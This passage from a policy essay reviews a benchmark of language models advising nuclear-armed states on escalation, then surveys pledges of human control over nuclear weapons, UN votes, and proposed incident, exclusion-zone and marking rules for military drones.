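*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used real countries and a much larger sample. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers cast each of the nine nuclear-armed states in turn as the country seeking advice. They asked eight models every question five times, which produced 380,560 answers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

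The models could choose from five escalation options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Jensen and colleagues mainly measured the share of answers that picted either nuclear option, rather than assigning scores to the options. This share ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, compared with 40% if the answers were picked at random. Almost all of the nuclear answers were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

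In one scenario, which resembles the danger common to the rivalries described above, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal during a war. When China was the attacker and the United States the victim, Gemini recommended a nuclear threat in the only answer the paper prints. It rejected a first strike as disproportionate and doing nothing as too weak.

The country in the leading role made a large difference:

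| Country seeking advice | Nuclear threat or use, all models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 31.1% | 13.8–55.0% |
| Pakistan | 19.9% | 8.9–34.6% |
| Russia | 16.9% | 10.8–28.1% |
| France | 16.8% | 9.0–26.6% |
| United Kingdom | 13.8% | 8.5–22.4% |
| China | 12.3% | 6.4–19.6% |
| India | 11.2% | 6.0–16.3% |
| Israel | 11.2% | 7.1–18.0% |
| United States | 9.6% | 5.5–12.6% |

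Jensen and colleagues report these rates for single countries, not for pairs of countries. The order partly matches the countries' stated nuclear doctrines. The models recommended nuclear options almost twice as often for Pakistan, which threatens early nuclear use, as for India, which promises not to use nuclear weapons first. In a closer review of a small sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its no-first-use policy. Doctrine cannot explain the whole order, because the United States has made no such promise and still had the lowest rate.

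In an earlier benchmark from some of the same researchers, models were instead most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain, according to Elbaum and Panter. That benchmark covered the use of force and intervention more generally, so both results may be right. Models may have learned from their training text that the United States often uses conventional force and that North Korea often makes nuclear threats. Jensen and colleagues warn that such differences may be strategically sensible and do not amount to bias.

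A model's associations with particular countries could still mislead officers who used it to predict what a rival would do. The benchmark tested recommendations, not forecasts, but a model might well draw on the same associations for both. If so, American or South Korean staff would get a higher estimate of *p*, the chance that the rival is about to attack, partly because the rival was North Korea, regardless of what its launchers were doing that day.

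Jensen and colleagues also tested whether alarming language changed the answers. One version added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that some advisers favoured a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and had no clear effect on the other five models. Suggesting a tactical strike instead had a clear effect only on DeepSeek. All the benchmark's questions were in English, which may also matter. Touchent (2026), cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese than in English.

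The models often gave different answers to the same question under the same conditions. A model's five answers to an escalation question all agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions they included both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. DeepSeek was the least consistent and Gemini the most, but Gemini also recommended nuclear use most often.

The format also limits these findings. A real adviser could suggest calling the other side or waiting for better intelligence, but the listed options included neither. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time, usually to combine options or attach conditions. The study also had no human comparison group. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier wargame about a crisis between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security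 experts, but that game had no nuclear options.

GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 benchmark answers, but it used nuclear weapons several times in only eight appearances in Payne's games with deadlines. At the benchmark's rate, the chance of even one nuclear use in a 16-turn game would be under 0.2%. Because the model was the same, the difference must come mainly from the set-up, including the reward for escalating, the history of earlier moves and the approach of a final turn. Neither figure measures how GPT-5.2 would advise a real government.

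### From playing a leader to advising one

Some military AI already resembles what these experiments tested. Staff officers can ask a language model to draft options or predict an enemy's next move, and Elbaum and Panter say that American national security agencies have begun using business versions of public models. Jensen and colleagues cite a March 2026 Washington Post report that Anthropic's Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran. Recommendations change with a few words of framing or on a second try, which matters for drafting options because an officer who asks only once will not know that the next answer might have been different.

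The experiments provide much less evidence about tools that sort intelligence. A model that never recommends a nuclear threat could still be bad at telling an exercise from a mobilisation. A sorting tool never chooses between conventional and nuclear force, but it might do harm by ranking a routine truck movement first in an officer's reading or by ranking the report that explains it too low. Researchers can test for these errors with material whose meaning they already know, whereas a nuclear wargame has no correct answers.

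Even for an adviser, the effect on a final decision depends on how much people rely on it. Suppose officers working alone would recommend a nuclear threat in 5% of crises and a model would do so in 20%. If they adopt the model's answer one time in five and otherwise follow their own judgement, their rate becomes

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%.

If officers follow the software's advice four times in five, because time is short or they trust it too much, the rate becomes 17%. The benchmark measured something like the 20%, but not how often officers would follow the advice, which Jensen and colleagues list as a question for future research.

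OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also replaced all of their models tested by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues, and the newer ones may escalate more or less often. The old results are still useful because anyone who has downloaded an open model such as Llama or Qwen can keep running it, and a military may be slow to replace software it has already approved for secret networks. But a defence ministry would need to test the exact version it uses, with its own instructions and documents attached.

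Researchers could use Lin-Greenberg's method to run the missing experiment on AI advisers, by giving the same crisis to two groups of officers, letting only one group consult an AI adviser, and comparing what they recommend. For India and Pakistan, the players would have to include officers who know how little time they would have in a real crisis.

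## Pledges of human control and proposed rules for unmanned systems

At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. These promises cover the last step before nuclear war. Rules for the earlier steps, where drones stray and software ranks targets, are mainly proposals.

### Who has promised what

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised, for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States also promised a "human in the loop" in its nuclear policy that year, as Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

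At a meeting in Peru on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government published this in its own account of the meeting. The statement is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers only the decision, not the work that informs it.

China has since returned to more general language. Its arms control white paper of November 2025 refers to human control over "relevant weapon systems", a phrase it had used at the UN in 2021, according to Saalman. Unlike the 2024 sentence, the phrase could cover conventional drones, but it doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and China can decide which systems are relevant. China has not renounced the 2024 statement, so it may be keeping its options open.

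In the most recent statement, on 19 October 2026, India's delegate Manish Tewari told a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India also said it was ready to turn its no-first-use promise into a multilateral legal commitment.

Pakistan, Russia, North Korea and Israel have said less about human control of nuclear weapons than the other five nuclear-armed states. Pakistan has endorsed a summit declaration on military AI in general. Russia's doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, but Russia has not joined that declaration or the other states' pledges of human control. North Korean law gives Kim Jong Un command of the country's nuclear forces but also orders an "automatic" strike if the command system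 is in danger. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly pledge human control over their launch.

| State | Statement on human control | Vote on UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint promise, 2022; with China, 2024 | Against |
| Britain, France | Joint promise, 2022 | Against |
| China | With the United States, 2024; broader wording, 2025 | Abstained |
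| India | Speech at the UN, 2026 | Abstained |
| Pakistan | General declaration on military AI, 2026 | Abstained |
| Russia, North Korea, Israel | No comparable pledge | Against |

These pledges are all political statements rather than treaties, and none lets another government inspect anything. Saalman warns that the American position may be changing, since the Trump administration has put competitiveness in AI ahead of regulation and has not published a nuclear policy of its own.

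### Votes and summits

The UN General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that no nuclear-armed state voted for it. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

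The United States, Britain and France opposed the resolution even though its demand is close to their own promise. One difference is that the resolution covers the whole command system, while their promise covers only actions they consider critical. The United States also objects to international rules on AI more broadly. It said a companion resolution on military AI risked creating "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

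Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026 as the first UN gathering on military AI. At a conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

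Support for voluntary principles has shrunk. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the texts of the first two summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in 2023 and 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed. The 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and robust testing, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Waldersee (2026), in a report of the same title, wrote that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some delegations hesitate. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's list, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has since grown to 45 countries, of which only Britain, France and Pakistan have nuclear weapons.

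### What a promise about launch leaves out

A promise of human control rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but this could have a drawback. *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by CNAS, a research institute in Washington, points out that assured automatic retaliation could keep a leader who fears decapitation from launching on a false alarm. But it also argues that a state would lose little if a rival cheated on such a promise, since most states would sign only if they already meant to keep humans in charge.

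The promise still allows some automation and the delegation of launch authority. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts Horowitz cites, would have automatically passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff. Officers would still have carried out the launch. Russia's Poseidon torpedo also fits the wording of the 2024 statement as long as a person orders its release. North Korea can spread launch authority among many officers without giving any of it to software.

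Most of the danger described in earlier sections arises before anyone considers launching. Human control ensures that a person decides whether to strike first, but not that the person's estimates are sound. Even if a state keeps its pledge of human control, misleading software or a wrecked warning radar can make an attack seem more likely, and software that finds mobile launchers can make striking first look more useful.

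The 2022 wording is the broadest, because "informing" presumably covers software that interprets warnings of a missile attack. It probably doesn't cover a conventional target list that happens to include a nuclear launcher, since nobody drew up the list to inform a nuclear decision. Saalman notes that the United States insists on "human control" for nuclear weapons but only "human judgement" for conventional ones. That distinction is hard to maintain with missiles like China's DF-26, which can carry either type of warhead.

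Governments have been reluctant to extend the promise of human control to conventional weapons, because they expect AI in those weapons to help them win wars. In November 2026 about 100 countries backed regulating weapons that operate with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. The talks ended with a pledge to work on possible rules for two more years, but no commitment to make them binding, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Rules on operating drones near a rival may be easier to agree on, since they would not require anyone to give up a weapon.

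### An incidents agreement for machines

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships sometimes bumped into each other, and their aircraft made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) lists the agreement's main duties. Ships must keep well clear of each other, avoid disrupting the other side's formations, and stay out of busy shipping lanes when manoeuvring. Ships on surveillance must keep their distance. The navies also agreed to exchange information about collisions and to meet every year.

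The agreement made collisions rarer and less severe, though Soviet warships still shoved American ones in the 1980s. It does not protect drones. In 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it before bringing it down. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, this would have broken the agreement if the drone had had a crew.

The 2014 memorandum between the United States and China on encounters at sea and in the air has similar gaps. It seems to exclude crewless warships. It tells commanders not to shine lasers at the other side's personnel but gives no guidance on blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link.

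CNAS and Horowitz have both proposed an "autonomous incidents agreement" to fill such gaps. Suppose an American crewless ship lost its link and headed towards a Chinese frigate. Under such an agreement, the ship could broadcast an agreed signal that nobody was controlling it, and American officers would confirm this by hotline. The frigate would keep clear and would not board it. Afterwards the navies would compare tracks and recordings. China might still suspect a trick, but it could check the American account against those records.

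Each side could check part of the other's compliance without seeing any code. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) lists position, speed, lights and radio broadcasts among the things others can observe. Observers cannot tell whether a person or software is steering, or what the craft will do if someone attacks it.

CNAS's earlier paper considers a "shoot-second" posture, in which autonomous craft fire only if fired upon. This would prevent any shooting if everyone followed the rule and every sensor worked, but a false alarm could start an exchange of fire. Suppose a craft wrongly concludes it is under attack in one encounter in 10,000, and two rival fleets have 5,000 encounters a year. The chance of at least one mistaken shot in a year is then 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%, and the craft fired upon would be entitled to shoot back. Requiring a person's approval before crewless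 craft fire in peacetime would be safer, though outsiders could not verify compliance.

The side that wants its rival to stay away would gain most by cheating. Ramming a drone kills nobody, and provoking one shows how its software reacts, which would be useful to know in a war. China could also leave the harassment to its coast guard and fishing boats. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that an agreement between navies would not cover them.

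The rules would be even harder to uphold in war. Before the First World War, the law required warships to stop merchant ships and protect their crews before sinking them. Submarines could not do this without surfacing and exposing themselves, so navies abandoned the rule. A rule requiring reconnaissance drones to announce themselves would probably fail just as quickly. CNAS tested its proposals in an exercise and concluded that either side might set them aside in a full-blown crisis.

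Russia and the United States could adopt the idea most easily, by extending the 1972 agreement to drones. That agreement was still in place in 2023, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The United States and China have more encounters to manage, and could add crewless craft to the memorandum on crisis communication they are already negotiating. CNAS suggests that Washington first declare unilaterally that it will apply the existing rules to its own drones.

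India and Pakistan promised in 1999 to conclude an agreement on incidents at sea but have not done so. India and China would need a similar agreement adapted to mountainous terrain, and their 2005 border protocol is an obvious place for it. North and South Korea would have to start answering each other's calls before they could negotiate one.

### Keeping drones away from nuclear sites and submarines

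An exclusion zone for drones could prevent some incidents, while an incidents agreement would only help explain them. The rival would also know that a drone inside the zone was either lost or there on purpose. If a drone entered by mistake, its owner would report it at once, and the other side could jam it or shoot it down without treating it as an attack.

The zone would have to be large to be useful. A drone flying at 150 km/h takes 20 minutes to cross 50 km, which leaves time for a telephone call. One flying at 450 km/h takes less than seven minutes. A munition that loses its link with half an hour of fuel left could fly 90 km at 180 km/h, so its software would also have to turn it away from the boundary. This depends on the munition being able to determine its position, which jamming can prevent.

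Ten separate zones with a radius of 50 km would cover about 79,000 square kilometres, roughly a tenth of Pakistan. Even a 10 km zone around the Kirana Hills would include Sargodha air base, which India attacked in May 2025. India would not promise to spare a base while aircraft were taking off from it to bomb India. Pakistan would also have an incentive to move more aircraft and missiles into the zone for protection. India could also use the zones to work out where to look, unless Pakistan drew some of them around unimportant places.

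A narrower rule might last longer. Each side could promise that any loitering munition sent near a listed nuclear site would destroy itself in the air if it found no target. The promise would do little to limit either side's military options and would address the accident that India's former defence chief described. Pakistan could examine the wreckage, though it could not check the programming in advance.

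At sea, nobody can keep drones 10 km away from a submarine without knowing where it is, so the exclusion zone would have to be an area in which the submarine could hide. An underwater drone that could hear a submarine 10 km away would cover about 314 square kilometres, so ten scattered drones would cover about 3.5% of a 300 km by 300 km zone in the South China Sea. Cheating with ten scattered drones would therefore gain the United States little. But if the same drones were spaced 20 km apart in a line outside the submarines' base, they could watch a 200 km front that every departing submarine might have to cross.

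China would therefore care most about the waters near its base, which are also where the US Navy would most want to look for Chinese attack submarines. China could also hide those submarines in the zone. It could not reliably detect American cheating, because small underwater drones are hard to find and CNAS considers their numbers unverifiable. The United States would also give up the right to operate in international waters, a right it has defended for generations.

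CNAS's 2024 report says neither country is likely to accept permanent zones. It suggests that during a crisis, either could instead announce areas where its own drones would fly or sail unarmed. This would not stop drones from following submarines, but it could prevent a lost drone from sinking a vessel. For some types of drone, the other side could see whether weapons were aboard.

Russia and NATO have a stronger shared interest in keeping drones away from submarine bases and warning radars, since drones have intruded on sites that serve each side's nuclear forces. But an agreement between them would not bind Ukraine, which struck the Armavir radar. India and Pakistan could more plausibly extend their 1988 agreement on nuclear installations to cover accidental drone impacts in peacetime. On the Korean Peninsula, restoring the 2018 no-fly zone would be easier than negotiating zones around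 nuclear sites whose locations the North keeps secret. India and China could also start at the border, because few of their drones there fly near nuclear forces.

Zones can also make an incident worse. Once two governments agree on a line, a drone that strays across it violates the agreement as well as a country's airspace. CNAS warns that in a crisis a government could treat such violations as justification for escalating.

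### Advance notice and marking

States already notify each other of some missile tests, and they could do the same for drones. A government might give a day's notice of any exercise involving more than 20 long-range drones within 100 km of the border. Drones could also broadcast their owner, position and a contact frequency, as airliners do. If one strayed, the other side could contact its owner and ask whether it was armed and where it would come down.

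CNAS has also considered marking drones with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. This seems less useful, because many drones switch between remote control and software during a flight, and operators have sometimes misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing. A rival who trusted such a signal but misread it could be worse off than one who had no signal. Marking a drone's owner is simpler, and radar can confirm whether the drone is at the position it broadcasts.

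Marking would change how a government interprets drones that stay silent. Suppose that 100 drones cross a border in peacetime, 90 of them strays and ten hostile. Without marking, each has a 10% chance of being hostile. If 95% of the strays broadcast their identity and the hostile ones do not, about 14 or 15 drones are silent, and 69% of those are hostile. The defender can worry less about most of the drones but has good reason to worry about the silent ones, even though four or five of them are strays with broken transmitters.

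An attacker could copy the broadcast. If half the hostile drones did so, 5.5% of the broadcasting drones would be hostile, so the signal would still be somewhat reassuring. A government planning a surprise attack would gain most from copying it, and could also use a notified exercise to bring drones close to the border. It could do so convincingly only once, but that might be enough for a surprise attack.

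India and China are the best candidates for marking drones, because they fly surveillance drones in peacetime and neither gains much from hiding every flight. The United States and China could use transponders on some patrols, though not on flights meant to be secret. Russia will not make its attack drones broadcast on the way to Ukraine, because that would make them easier to shoot down. But it could warn NATO countries when one goes astray, as Belarus warned Poland in 2025.

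India and Pakistan already notify each other of some military exercises and could add large exercises involving drones. Marking individual drones would be harder, because militants would not comply and either army could send unmarked drones and blame militants. South Korea could require its civilians to mark their drones, but anyone flying a leaflet drone over Pyongyang would probably switch off its identifying transmitter.
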